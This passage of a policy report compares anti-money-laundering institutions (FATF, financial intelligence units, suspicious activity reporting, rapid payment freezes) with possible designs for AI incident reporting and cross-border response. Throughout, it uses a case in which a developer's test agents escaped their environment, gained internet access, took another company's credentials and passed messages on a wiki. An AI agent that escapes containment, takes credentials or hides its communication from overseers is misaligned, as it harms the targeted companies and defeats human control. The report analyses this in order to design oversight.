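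The suspension is only partial. Russia must still apply the standards and pay its contributions, and it keeps its full rights in FATF's Eurasian regional body. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to put Russia on its black list. In February 2025, FATF's then president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, said the "unprecedented" suspension was different from any listing process, according to AML Intelligence. A listing would also need the consensus of a plenary that includes China, India and Brazil.

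Russian officials still take the standards seriously, at least in public. Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that the bank was preparing for a FATF evaluation in 2028 and that trade with friendly countries depended on it, according to *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency Prime. A week later, President Putin said that Russia follows the international standards, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин* (2026). These statements do not prove that Russia complies, but they suggest that a government can lose its say in FATF and still see a practical reason to follow its rules.

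An AI incident network would need to keep sending alerts to a suspended country. Otherwise, the country would lose them when mistrust was highest and when it was most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Governments could avoid this by keeping the emergency channel separate from membership of the body that writes the standards. The US-China incident channel is already separate, since it belongs to no wider organisation.

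### A club of willing states or a UN body?

FATF's members are 38 countries and territories and two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Of the 205 participants, 167 have no seat of their own in the plenary that writes the rules. Their regional bodies may attend its meetings, join its working groups and comment on drafts, but they are not part of the consensus.

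The imbalance matters most when FATF puts pressure on a country. In February and June 2026 it added Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Iraq to the grey list, and none of them has its own seat. FATF also lists members, and it added South Africa on the same day it suspended Russia.

A government may adopt a rule it resents to protect its access to foreign banks, so wide adoption does not show that countries outside the plenary regard the rules as legitimate. FATF's recent reforms suggest that its members see a problem. It has invited Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica to its meetings as guests, and in February 2026 it agreed on measures to give the regional bodies more of a voice. In June, FATF (2026) launched a Global Strategy Group in which the heads of those bodies advise its president. It also admitted as an observer a network of central banks and financial regulators from 83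 developing economies. These changes, which came more than 35 years after FATF began, offer consultation but give the regional bodies and their members no share in the final decision.

People who favour a club for AI want it to be small so that a few governments can agree quickly, begin with the countries where developers are based, and share sensitive details with partners they trust. Others can join once the arrangement works, as Shankar proposed for the G7's Hiroshima process. FATF, for example, moved into terrorist financing quickly in 2001 because it did not have to wait for nearly 200 governments to negotiate and ratify a treaty. Supporters of a club argue that a universal negotiation would take years and produce rules weak enough for everyone to sign, while incidents continued.

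Supporters of a UN body argue that AI could harm people in any country, wherever its developers are based, so every country should help decide what developers must disclose and who receives a warning. Ho and colleagues add that the benefits of AI may not reach the societies that need them most. A treaty could also create legal duties, which FATF's mandate expressly does not. The UN's aviation agency, for example, rests on a treaty that almost every state has joined. Supporters can also argue that rules written by rich countries may look to other countries like a way to protect the rich countries' own companies.

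Neither a treaty nor a club would by itself solve the hardest problem, which is persuading states to take part. A UN treaty that the United States or China refused to join would have the same gap as a club that left them out. Ho and colleagues list participation among the main challenges for an international AI standard-setter, along with keeping up with fast-changing risks and staying within a suitable scope.

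The two approaches also overlap more than the debate suggests. FATF's Recommendation 6 turns UN Security Council sanctions against terrorists into practical requirements for countries, and in June 2026 FATF amended it to match the Council's exemptions for humanitarian aid. The UN places the legal obligation on every member state, and FATF works out the details and checks whether countries have followed them.

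For incident response, a club seems the better starting point, because only a few governments can quickly reach the developers that hold the evidence. Countries outside FATF's plenary may object to following rules they did not write. An AI club might impose few new rules on outsiders, since they have no frontier developers, but they could miss a warning that their hospitals or power grids were at risk. The club could address much of this problem by committing its members from the start to warn any affected country, whether or not it belongs.

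## When must a firm report, and what do too many reports do?

Governments in a network can share only what a company has told one of them. Banks must report suspicions without waiting for proof, so the authorities receive information early. But they also receive millions of reports a year, and investigators have to find the few that matter.

### One report, from alert to police

Suppose the sham consultancy from the laundering example has its account at a US bank, and the bank's monitoring software flags the consultancy's fees and loan. A compliance officer looks for evidence of an ordinary explanation, such as employees or earlier contracts, and finds none.

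The bank now has to file a suspicious activity report. According to Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (2024), US law requires one when a bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that transactions of $5,000 or more involve criminal money, evade reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank that overlooked obvious warning signs can still be at fault. The rule also covers attempted transactions, which is the closest finance comes to a duty to report near misses. If the consultancy cancelled the loan after an awkward question from the bank, the bank would still have to report it.

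The bank must file its report within 30 calendar days of detecting the facts. If the payments continue, it can file a follow-up report on the later activity instead of a new report for each payment. It must not tell the consultancy, or almost anyone else, that the report exists. FATF's Recommendations call for legal protection for firms and employees who report in good faith, even if they did not know which crime was involved and even if no crime took place. That protection covers disclosing a customer's confidential information, but not failures in the bank's own controls.

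The report goes into the database of FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and gave law enforcement and other users about 540 analytical reports. Investigators also search the database themselves. Staff at 464 agencies can use FinCEN's search tool, and total searches exceeded 63.9 million, most of them through direct links to federal agencies' own systems. A detective who already suspects the consultancy can find the bank's report by searching for the consultancy's name, but if nobody suspects it, the report may go unread.

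Failing to report can lead to very large fines. In October 2024, US regulators fined TD Bank about $3 billion for offences that included wilfully failing to report $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions, according to Law360. Banks face no comparable penalty for reporting innocent customers, who have included the former presidential candidate Bob Dole.

### How larger fines can make reports less useful

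Takáts (2006) models this imbalance mathematically in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. He argues that if fines for missed cases are high enough, banks will report so much that their reports no longer help the police choose whom to investigate.

The model begins with a single transaction, which the bank can pay to monitor. If it does, it sees a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low (apparently innocent). The signal is right more often than not, but never certain. The bank then decides whether to pay to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

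A bank that sees a low signal compares the cost of reporting with the fine it can expect if it stays silent. It reports when

*probability of laundering despite the low signal × probability that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of a report.*

If the fine for failing to report is large enough, a bank will report even transactions that look innocent. It then reports everything, so the government learns nothing from the fact that a report exists.

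As an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering, that the bank's signal of laundering is right 90% of the time, and that monitoring a transaction costs €50 and reporting it €100. The signal flags nine laundering transactions and 99 innocent ones. If the bank reports only the flagged transactions, the police might uncover the truth about 74% of them and 1% of the others. If the bank reports everything, the police have to spread their effort evenly and uncover the truth about only 9%.

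| Fine for a missed case | Reports per 1,000 transactions | Reports that concern laundering | Laundering cases uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the bank does not monitor) | 0 | – | 0.9 |
| About €0.7 million to €8.9 million | 108 | 1 in 12 | 6.7 |
| Above €8.9 million | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.9 |

Very high fines therefore catch no more launderers than no fines at all, while the banks and the government pay for monitoring and paperwork. Takáts recommends lower fines, and a fine-free period for banks with good reporting records. A second proposal would charge banks a fee for each report, because every report makes the others a little less useful. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so the fee would discourage weak reports without becoming a tax.

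In Takáts's model, counterintuitively, fines for failing to report should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, the government investigates more, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught. If the fine rises too, the combination can lead the bank to report everything. Takáts thinks the Patriot Act, passed after the 11 September 2001 attacks, made this mistake.

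US data fit the theory. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors' priorities and budgets also affect how many cases they bring, so the figures do not show that excess reports caused the decline. FinCEN provided more direct evidence about motives in 2005, when it expressed concern that financial institutions increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid scrutiny, whether or not the reported conduct was suspicious.

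Evidence from Italy is mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data on report quality to compare banks before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy had asked banks to use more of their own judgement, and concluded that false alarms had probably increased while missed cases had fallen.

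The inspection study is the stronger test, because dalla Pellegrina and colleagues had to infer the trend in missed cases from a theoretical model. The inspection study's result is also compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting at first and damages it only beyond a certain point, which the inspected Italian banks may not have reached. Regulators therefore cannot tell from a rising number of reports alone whether the system is getting better or worse.

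### How many reports do investigators use?

US suspicious activity reports rose from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025. FinCEN's annual review does not give the share that investigators used, but figures from the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, give some idea of how investigators use them. In 88.6% of the cases it opened in 2025, the main subject already appeared in at least one report from a bank or other business, including routine reports of large cash transactions. Only 11.7% of its investigations began with such a report, usually a suspicious activity report.

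The FBI figures suggest that only a small fraction of suspicious activity reports concern people the bureau is investigating. Subjects of the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists appeared in about 20,000 reports, or 0.4% of the year's total. This figure does not measure how many reports are useful, since hundreds of other agencies also search the database. In a survey of about 1,400 users of FinCEN's database, 90% said the data had helped them identify new leads, although people who regularly use a database are likely to be the ones who find it helpful.

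The United Kingdom received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that such reports helped deny criminals £230.4 million in the financial year ending 2023. That was 36% of the value of all assets denied that year. The authorities might have found some or all of that money without the reports.

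A large collection of reports can thus be useful for looking up a known suspect but poor at revealing a new one. An investigator with a name can ignore the millions of reports about other people, so excessive reporting does less damage than Takáts's model implies. But incident response needs early warning. If an AI agent is attacking a company's systems, a report that becomes useful only after someone else has identified the agent comes too late to help contain it.

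In the UK, a firm that suspects a transaction can also file a report requesting a legal defence against money-laundering charges before proceeding, which gives the authorities a chance to refuse. The UK received 57,666 of these requests in 2024–25. An AI law could similarly require a developer to notify an authority before restarting a test that it stopped for safety reasons. No outside authority had a say when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity test in July.

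### Reforms in the United States and the EU

US regulators have moved towards Takáts's view. On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule under which supervisors would concentrate on significant or systemic failures instead of minor technical ones (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Proposes New Rule*, 2026). FinCEN (2026) says the rule would let banks focus their resources on higher-risk activity. In the proposal, FinCEN also accepts that a financial institution cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction (JD Supra, *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*).

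However, the consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposal does not revise the requirements for suspicious activity reports. It would lower the chance of punishment for a small failure, which could still reduce defensive reporting if Takáts is right. Nobody can test this yet, because the proposal was not final in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether the rule would make supervision smarter or weaker.

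The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority has consulted on draft common standards for reporting suspicious activity, according to AMLP Forum's *NCA issues latest edition of the SARs Reporter Booklet*. Common standards could make reports from different countries easier to compare, but would not by themselves reduce the number of reports.

### Three triggers for the Hugging Face breach

An AI law can require a firm to report after harm, on suspicion, or whenever an event on a fixed list occurs. The table applies these triggers to the Hugging Face breach, using both the five-day deadline the EU code of practice sets for a cybersecurity breach and the 30 days US banks have to report.

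| Reporting trigger | Event that starts the clock | Due within 5 days | Due within 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, injury or catastrophic damage | None | No report | No report |
| Any damage to another company | 20 July: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | 25 July | 19 August |
| Suspicion that agents have escaped their test environment | 27 June: an alert reaches OpenAI's responders | 2 July | 27 July |
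| Listed event: a model gains internet access against its developer's intention | Late May: a team sees an agent reach the internet | Early June | Late June |

The first row reflects the harm conditions in the US state laws, not their separate provision on deception. A lower harm threshold would have produced a report, but only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and the companies had begun comparing evidence. Officials could still have used the report to check the repairs.

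A duty to report on suspicion would have worked much better with a short deadline. A report on 2 July would have arrived nine days before the break-in began. Under a bank's deadline, OpenAI could have waited until six days after its own public announcement. But a suspicion trigger depends on staff recognising suspicious activity, and those who saw no need to stop the test might not have thought a report necessary either. A "reason to suspect" standard would at least let a regulator challenge that judgement later.

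Firms need less judgement to apply a list of reportable events. Takáts notes that fixed rules, such as the duty to report cash transactions above $10,000, are also easier to enforce because an authority can check afterwards whether the event took place. Launderers can avoid the cash rule by splitting transactions to stay below the threshold, yet it still produced 21.5 million US reports in 2025. A list of AI events could similarly produce reports of trivial internet connections while missing events nobody had thought to include, such as agents passing messages on an abandoned wiki.

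Officials could have learned from a report in June that OpenAI's agents were getting out of their test environment, though not that Hugging Face was in danger. They could then have asked OpenAI to stop the test or prove that it had closed the gap. The report would have become more useful on 16 July, when Hugging Face said it had told law enforcement about the intrusion. An office with both pieces of information could have asked OpenAI to check its agents that day, four days before the companies made the connection themselves.

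Arnold and Llerena want loss of control and the theft of a model to be reportable even when they cause no harm. They would also include other events likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or signs of advanced abilities in cybersecurity or biology. If a full report would interfere with the response, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers should report near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities.

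It seems best to require developers to report any event on a short list within a few days, and to report other serious suspicions too. The first notice should need only the basic facts, because a developer that has to explain an incident before reporting it will report late.

Lawmakers should not copy the financial secrecy rule in full. If a developer suspects a user of running scams, warning that user could help them escape. In the Hugging Face breach, there was no suspect to tip off, and the company under attack needed to know as soon as possible. An AI rule could forbid developers from alerting a suspected user while requiring them to warn potential victims.

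### Should a report be free of penalties?

Governments that want early reports can make reporting safer by promising not to penalise companies for what they disclose. They can also make waiting harder to justify by requiring companies to report a mere concern, before they know whether anything serious has happened.

A company that faces no penalty for reporting may still stay silent to protect its reputation. Requiring companies to report concerns gives authorities earlier information, but if authorities also impose heavy fines for every unreported concern, companies have the same reason as banks to report everything.

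*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* traces much of this conflict to the two goals of learning from incidents and holding companies accountable for them. Few systems pursue both, because companies will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. The paper suggests that governments may need separate systems. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, alongside its other rules.

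The argument for lower fines is also weaker for AI developers than for banks. Takáts treats banks as "honest informants" because they report on their customers, whereas a developer whose model breaks into another company's systems is reporting on itself. Good-faith protection mainly shields a bank from legal risk when it discloses customers' secrets, but a developer would want protection from the consequences of its own mistakes. If the law granted that in full, a developer could avoid responsibility for serious negligence by filing a report.

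A workable compromise would bar fines based on the contents of a promptly filed near-miss report, but keep penalties for concealing a listed event. Victims should still be able to claim compensation. The law would also need a minimum standard for monitoring. In Takáts's model, a bank that does not monitor has nothing to report, and a developer could likewise avoid finding anything to report by not looking at what its agents do. Arnold and Llerena similarly point out that companies have a reason to skip or weaken risk assessments if an assessment triggers a reporting duty.

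### Can a handful of developers send too many reports?

Over-reporting looks unlikely when only a few companies train frontier models. Suppose ten developers together send 200 reports a year to an office with five analysts, each of whom can examine 100 reports a year in depth. The analysts can read every report and have time left for follow-up questions.

Now suppose the duty also covers thousands of companies that use AI, and the office receives 50,000 reports, of which 40 are serious. Software screens the reports first, catching 90% of the serious cases and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It passes on 36 serious cases and 2,498 false alarms. The same five analysts can examine only 500 reports. If they chose from the flagged reports at random, they would examine about seven of the serious cases and miss the other 33, four because the software didn't flag them and 29 because the analysts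 didn't have time to examine them. The office would need 26 analysts to examine every flagged report.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly accurate filter can still leave too much work when serious cases are rare. Better software that lowered the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the flagged reports to about 536, which five analysts could almost finish.

A few developers could also file too many reports on their own. One company may run thousands of agents at once, and each post on the German wiki could have counted as a separate event. The number of reports depends largely on whether the law counts each action or the whole incident. Follow-up reports like those banks use are a simple solution, since a developer could file one report on the wiki incident and update it as it learned more.

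Officials who deal with only ten companies can also call a developer's security team to ask how worried it is and why, an advantage FinCEN lacks with its roughly 335,000 registered filers. Takáts's result depends on the authority seeing little more than whether a report exists, but these officials do not have to rely on the report alone. They can also notice when one company files far more, or far less, than the others.

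Reports from outside the developer are also useful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US reached the authorities. Most of those reports came from one central system, and at least ten others contributed. In AI, outsiders found both the Hugging Face intrusion and the agents on the wiki. A voluntary channel for victims and researchers would have collected evidence that OpenAI did not have.

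At the current scale, too few reports are a greater danger than too many. Governments can set a broad reporting duty for frontier developers, covering near misses and serious suspicions, because a small office can read everything they send. For the much larger group of companies that use AI, a narrower duty based on serious harm and a few listed events makes more sense, at least until an authority has shown that it can handle more reports.

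## How do national units share intelligence, and can they act in time?

A firm reports to one government, but the people at risk may live in another country. FIUs partly address this by sending each other requests and unprompted warnings. Their rules cover what they may ask for, what they may do with the answer and when they may refuse. These exchanges help investigators build a case, but they are often too slow to stop a payment, so police forces and FIUs have set up separate emergency schemes.

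### From one FIU to another

Suppose the FIU in country A is investigating the gang that moved its fraud money through a sham consultancy in B and into a block of flats in C. It can see the payments to the consultancy but not what the consultancy did with the money, so it sends a request to B's FIU over the Egmont Secure Web, an encrypted network for FIUs.

Under the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), which bind its members, a request should be specific. A's FIU should describe the case, explain the link to B and say how it will use the answer. It should not send the same question to a long list of countries unless it can explain why each is involved. A vague request risks a refusal or a poor answer because it looks like a "fishing expedition", according to the *International Co-operation on Money Laundering Detection, Investigation,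 and Prosecution Handbook* (2025) from FATF, the Egmont Group, INTERPOL and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

B's FIU should share whatever it could obtain for a case of its own. FATF's Recommendation 29 is the basis for giving FIUs access to a wide range of financial, administrative and police information. Recommendation 40 covers cooperation between countries outside formal legal procedures. According to the handbook, it is good practice to reply in two stages. B's FIU first sends what it can find quickly in its own databases, then asks banks and other authorities for the rest.

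The consultancy's bank records show the loan to the company in C. B's FIU can tell C's FIU about the loan in a spontaneous disclosure, but it needs A's permission before passing on anything it learned from A.

B's FIU may not have the records. FATF, Egmont Group, INTERPOL and UNODC found that some FIUs cannot get financial information from a bank without a formal legal request or an earlier suspicious activity report on the same case. Others routinely send bank statements, lists of assets and the internet addresses customers used. Egmont surveys its members' powers every two years, so an FIU can check what a counterpart can do before sending a request.

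The Egmont Group encourages members to send at least an interim, partial or negative reply to a request within 30 business days. The sender of an urgent request can set a shorter deadline, which the other FIU should do its best to meet. The Egmont Group's *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2013), last revised in 2024, advises that FIUs should ideally check the secure network every day.

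Those response times suit investigations that last months. If a government had sent an ordinary request about the Hugging Face intrusion on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced it, an interim reply could have met the 30-day target as late as 27 August, five weeks after OpenAI spoke about the intrusion publicly.

### Who may use the information?

An FIU may use the information it receives only for the purpose it gave in its request. A's FIU needs B's consent to give B's answer to the police. The Egmont Group limits the delay by telling members to grant consent promptly and as widely as possible. A's FIU can also name the police in its original request and assume that B agrees unless B explicitly refuses. B should refuse only on limited grounds, such as a risk to a criminal investigation or clearly disproportionate harm to someone's legitimate interests.

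The rules also restrict when an FIU may refuse to help at all:

| Acceptable reasons to refuse | Unacceptable reasons to refuse |
| --- | --- |
| The other FIU cannot protect the information | The case also involves tax |
| The other FIU does not reciprocate, or repeatedly cooperates poorly | Banks have a duty of secrecy (legal privilege is an exception) |
| Helping would impede an investigation already under way | The other FIU is a different kind of body, such as a police unit |

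An FIU that refuses to share information must justify its decision. Reciprocity means that each FIU is expected to share what its own law allows it to get, even if the two sides have different powers or hold different kinds of data.

That version of reciprocity would suit AI incidents. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would receive few reports to trade, and a strict like-for-like exchange would exclude them. They could still offer evidence from victims, such as logs from a hospital that AI agents had hacked.

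Limits on use matter even more for AI. A leak from an FIU can warn a suspect, but a leaked AI incident report could teach someone how to carry out an attack. A foreign government told about an unknown software flaw could protect its own hospitals, or it could let its intelligence service use the flaw against other countries before anyone fixed it. Governments would need to agree in advance that recipients may use incident reports only for defence, though they would struggle to verify compliance.

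EU FIUs can sometimes compare information without revealing it. Their shared system, FIU.net, converts names and other details into codes that are hard to reverse, then compares the codes held by different FIUs. An FIU learns that another country's FIU has a file on the same person without seeing that file. AI incident offices could compare stolen credentials the same way, though in the Hugging Face breach they would have had nothing to compare until OpenAI found the credentials on 20 July.

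### Independence, and what happens when a member breaks the rules

An FIU should be able to decide what to analyse and share without pressure from politicians, police or businesses. The handbook gives the example of a foreign request to suspend a transaction. If someone with ties to the account holder can interfere, or hears about the request early, the money may disappear. FIUs also share more readily with counterparts they expect to keep their information confidential.

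An AI incident office could face similar pressure. If it sat inside a ministry that promotes the national AI industry, its staff might hesitate to tell another government that a leading company had lost control of a model. Other countries might withhold details of software flaws from an office inside an intelligence service.

Egmont can discipline a member for significant breaches of its Principles, but not for ignoring its operational guidance. In July 2017 it suspended Nigeria's FIU over concerns about how the unit protected confidential information and whether it was independent of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, the law enforcement agency that housed it. Nigeria passed a law in 2018 that made the FIU independent, and Egmont lifted the suspension that September.

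The threat of exclusion evidently helped produce a reform that other members wanted. But for more than a year, Nigeria's investigators and their foreign partners had less access to each other's intelligence. An AI network could withhold only information about software flaws or unreleased models from a careless member, rather than suspend it.

### Intelligence is not yet evidence

Once A's FIU knows about the flats, the police in A know where to look, but they usually can't use the FIU's information in court. To obtain evidence or seize the flats, A has to use mutual legal assistance. FATF, Egmont Group, INTERPOL and UNODC describe the differences:

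| | Exchange between FIUs | Mutual legal assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Find leads and check facts | Obtain evidence for court, or have another country seize assets |
| Who communicates | The two FIUs directly | Designated central authorities, sometimes through foreign or other ministries |
| Powers | What the FIU can already obtain under its own law | Compulsory measures, such as an order to produce bank records |
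| Time | Days to months; Egmont's target for an interim reply is 30 business days | Slower, with no standard deadline |

The handbook calls mutual legal assistance "lengthy" but gives no typical duration. A single average would mean little anyway, because a request to confirm a company's registration is much simpler than one to confiscate a building.

Countries can shorten the process by exchanging intelligence before sending a legal request. In early 2025, Dutch financial investigators worked directly with Indonesia's FIU on a scam case, with help from a Dutch police officer posted in Indonesia. They used what they learned to write a narrower legal request, which produced substantial results quickly, according to the handbook. An early exchange may also reveal that a suspect has no account in the country, which makes a request unnecessary.

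FIUs can also analyse a case together. In 2024, the Italian, Spanish and Dutch units combined their data on a payment company that operated across Europe without a licence there. They concluded that the wider group had laundered €95 million between 2021 and 2024. No single country had all the information. The case suggests that joint analysis could help detect AI incidents that look minor in each country, but the FIUs uncovered the scheme only after years of payments.

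Even good intelligence often does not lead to convictions. When FATF (2025) launched the handbook, it noted that its evaluations consistently found the investigation, prosecution and punishment of money laundering to be among the weakest areas worldwide.

Intelligence is usually enough to contain an AI incident. A developer that knows which account is attacking a hospital can suspend that account without evidence that would satisfy a judge. But prosecutors and victims may need the logs later, and companies may delete them long before a legal request arrives. An urgent request should therefore ask the developer to preserve the logs as well as stop the activity.

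### Stopping a payment

Criminals can move money through several countries in minutes. FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026) describes authorities working within legal and procedural limits "while criminals act in real time". FATF's revised standards now require countries to be able to suspend payments and freeze assets rapidly. In July 2025, some 30 years after it began, the Egmont Group added a principle on quickly exchanging the information needed to suspend a transaction, and another on preparing an emergency response framework where needed.

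Some FIUs still have no power to suspend a transaction, so the Egmont Group advises members to check what a counterpart can do before asking it to stop a payment.

In 2022, INTERPOL launched a stop-payment mechanism called I-GRIP (Global Rapid Intervention of Payments). Police in the victim's country send the payment date, amount, account numbers and bank names to the INTERPOL office in the country where the money went. Authorities there try to block the payment under their own law. INTERPOL supplies the contacts and the channel but cannot freeze an account itself.

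In the United States, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team works with banks to freeze fraudulent transfers, and FinCEN's Rapid Response Program contacts FIUs abroad. Singapore leads FRONTIER+, which connects national anti-scam centres and had 14 members by May 2026.

In 2024, I-GRIP helped authorities secure almost all of the $42.3 million that a Singapore commodity firm had lost to fraud. Criminals posing as a supplier persuaded the firm to send the money to an account in Timor-Leste on 19 July. According to Tech Monitor, the firm discovered the fraud four days later, when the real supplier reported that it had not been paid. Singapore's police contacted their counterparts through INTERPOL, and Timor-Leste's FIU intercepted $39.3 million overnight. Authorities later seized another $2.6 million in cash, and Indonesia's FIU intercepted $200,000.

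The table compares this case with two from Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026).

| Money sent to | Time from payment to discovery | Amount at risk | Intercepted or seized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timor-Leste, 2024 | 4 days | $42.3 million | $39.3 million overnight (93%) |
| Oman, 2026 | 1 day | $6.6 million | $6.6 million (100%) |
| Hong Kong, 2026 | Up to 4 days | $26.5 million | More than $11.1 million (42%) |

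In the Hong Kong case, a caller posing as the chairman of a company's headquarters persuaded its Singapore chief executive to fund a fake acquisition. The company sent the money to two accounts in Singapore, and the criminals wired most of it onwards before anyone reported the fraud. Hong Kong's police had to look for the money in bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

A fast report improves the odds of recovering stolen money, but the window closes when the criminals move it again, and these cases do not support a fixed limit of 24 or 72 hours. Timor-Leste's FIU recovered nearly everything after four days because most of the money was still there. In two smaller frauds in 2025, some of the victims' money went to Malaysia on the day they paid, and Malaysian authorities recovered just over S$19,000 of the S$70,000 lost.

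The Oman case also shows the value of having a contact who can make introductions. Oman was not a member of FRONTIER+, so Singapore's police asked the anti-fraud centre in Dubai, which was a member, to put them in touch with the Omani authorities. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) credits I-GRIP with blocking the same payment, so both channels probably helped.

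### How much money do these schemes recover?

Police tend to publicise their successes, so the cases above are weak evidence of the usual result. Figures from whole operations are less favourable. In February 2026, FATF's plenary heard about a FRONTIER+ operation that handled more than 9,000 scam reports. Lokmat Times' *Fraud fight tops FATF agenda as global network meets in Mexico City* (2026) gives losses of more than €192 million and seizures of more than €17 million, about 9% of the losses.

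Lokmat Times attributes the operation to 11 jurisdictions, but the matching police record, Singapore Police Force's *Seven Law Enforcement Agencies Collaborate In Major Anti-Scam Operations* (2025), lists only seven participants. The larger number may refer to the membership of FRONTIER+, which had ten members at the time and has grown since.

A second operation, in spring 2026, did better:

| FRONTIER+ operation | Reported losses | Money seized | Seizures as a share of losses |
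| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April–May 2025, all participants | $225 million | $20 million | 9% |
| April–May 2025, Singapore only | $30.6 million | $5.9 million | 19% |
| March–May 2026, all participants | $752 million | $161 million | 21% |
| March–May 2026, Singapore only | $54.7 million | $27.5 million | 50% |

These figures don't measure how often urgent requests succeed, because the losses come from all the cases police investigated, including any that victims reported too late. Seized money is also not necessarily returned. A few large cases can change the result too. If Singapore's 2026 total includes the fake acquisition, that one fraud accounts for about two-thirds of its losses. The rise from 9% to 21% may therefore reflect the mix of cases as much as better cooperation.

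In the 2025 operation, police froze more than 32,600 accounts holding an average of only about $600 each. The 2026 average was about $1,600. Many accounts were probably nearly empty by the time police reached them. Freezing them could still stop criminals from using them against the next victim.

INTERPOL reports larger totals. It helped countries intercept more than $500 million in the first years of I-GRIP, and its 97-country operation in early 2026 intercepted $293 million by all methods. We can't calculate a recovery rate from either total without matching figures for losses. Rapid interception schemes clearly save some victims from ruin, but most of the money stolen in a wave of fraud is still not recovered.

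### What is the AI equivalent of freezing a payment?

In an AI incident, the nearest equivalent to a hold on a payment is to suspend whatever the harmful activity depends on. For a scam, that could be the user's account with a model provider. For agents that have left their test environment, it could be the agents themselves, the credentials they are using or the servers they run on. Like a payment hold, the suspension should be narrow and temporary. Switching off an entire model would be closer to closing a bank, because it could also cut off hospitals and businesses unconnected to the incident.

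Private companies hold most of this power. A developer can suspend accounts and agents on its own systems, and a cloud company can shut down servers it rents out. The company under attack can block access to its own systems but can't stop the agents from moving to another target. If someone runs an openly available model on privately owned machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 for its investigation, the model's developer has no account to suspend.

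Governments have less direct control. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power may not cover unreleased models, and recalling a model is a poor way to stop one group of agents within an hour.

Experience in finance shows that governments need four things to act quickly across a border: a named contact, a secure channel, agreed limits on how recipients use the information, and someone with the power to act before a court order. The US-China line provides a channel, but neither government has made its staffing public. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act permits confidential sharing with some countries, which helps with limits on use. Neither arrangement gives the official who receives a warning the power to act on it.

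A government could fill that gap by requiring each frontier developer to keep someone on call who can suspend accounts and agents. It could also let a designated office order a short hold, perhaps 48 hours, that only a court could extend. The time limit would protect companies from a mistaken or politically motivated foreign request. The office receiving a request should decide for itself under its own law, as Timor-Leste's FIU did.

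The office would still have to find the right developer. Police can send a stop-payment request to the right country because a payment record shows the receiving bank. The logs of an AI attack may not identify the developer, as Hugging Face found, so an AI incident office would have to ask every frontier developer whether the activity was theirs. Egmont discourages such broad requests, but they would be manageable with so few frontier developers. The office would also need to send them at the first sign of an intrusion, because stopping an agent does not recover data it has already copied, whereas a hold on a payment can keep stolen money in an account for its owner.

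## May competing firms warn one another?

Companies could also connect the evidence themselves by warning each other instead of waiting for an incident office to ask. US banks have had a legal way to do this since 2001, which they needed because a customer may sue a bank for telling a rival about them. AI developers also worry that talking to competitors could break antitrust law.

### Why a refused customer can go next door

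Suppose the bank in country B becomes suspicious of the sham consultancy, reports it to B's FIU and closes its account. The next day, the consultancy applies to another bank. Its registration papers are in order, and the new bank can't see the old payments. The first bank must keep its report secret. It could describe the payments without mentioning the report, but it owes its former customer confidentiality and might be sued if its suspicion is wrong. It also gains nothing by helping a competitor. The FIU may eventually connect the two banks' reports, but only after the second bank becomes suspicious too.

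A scammer who uses AI has the same option. If one developer suspends the account, the scammer can open another with a rival.

### Laws that let banks share

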